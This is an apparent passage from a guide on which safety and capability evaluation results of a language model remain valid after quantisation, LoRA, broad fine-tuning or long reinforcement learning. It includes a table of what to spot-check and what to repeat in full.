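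The advice on quantisation has the least evidence behind it. The detection studies show that quantisation changes outputs, but they didn't measure its effect on refusals, so we can't assume that refusals are unaffected. The advice on long RL relies partly on Olmo 3, whose safety score rose sharply during the longer RL run. Other RL experiments mostly preserved old abilities, so the table lists only spot checks of abilities that the reward doesn't cover.

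An API user who detects a change usually can't tell which row applies. It makes sense to spot-check refusals and the tasks the user depends on first, and to treat the change as broad SFT if either check fails.

| Update | Old results that still count | Spot-check | Repeat in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Records of the model's parent and training data; ability scores well clear of their limits, if the spot checks pass | Each old ability, refusals, long answers | Any result close to its limit; probe thresholds and false-alarm rates |
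| Small LoRA on narrow data | Scores on abilities unrelated to the new data, if the spot checks pass | Each category of old ability; dangerous capabilities outside the new subject | Refusals; misbehaviour on unrelated prompts; dangerous capabilities in the new subject; probe thresholds |
| Broad SFT | None, except as a baseline for comparison | Dangerous capabilities that the new data doesn't touch | Refusals, misbehaviour, all old abilities, answer formats, probes and circuits |
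| Long RL | None, except as a baseline for comparison | Factual recall and other abilities that the reward doesn't cover | Safety by type of request, dangerous capabilities, rewarded skills (including problems solved earlier in the run), probes |
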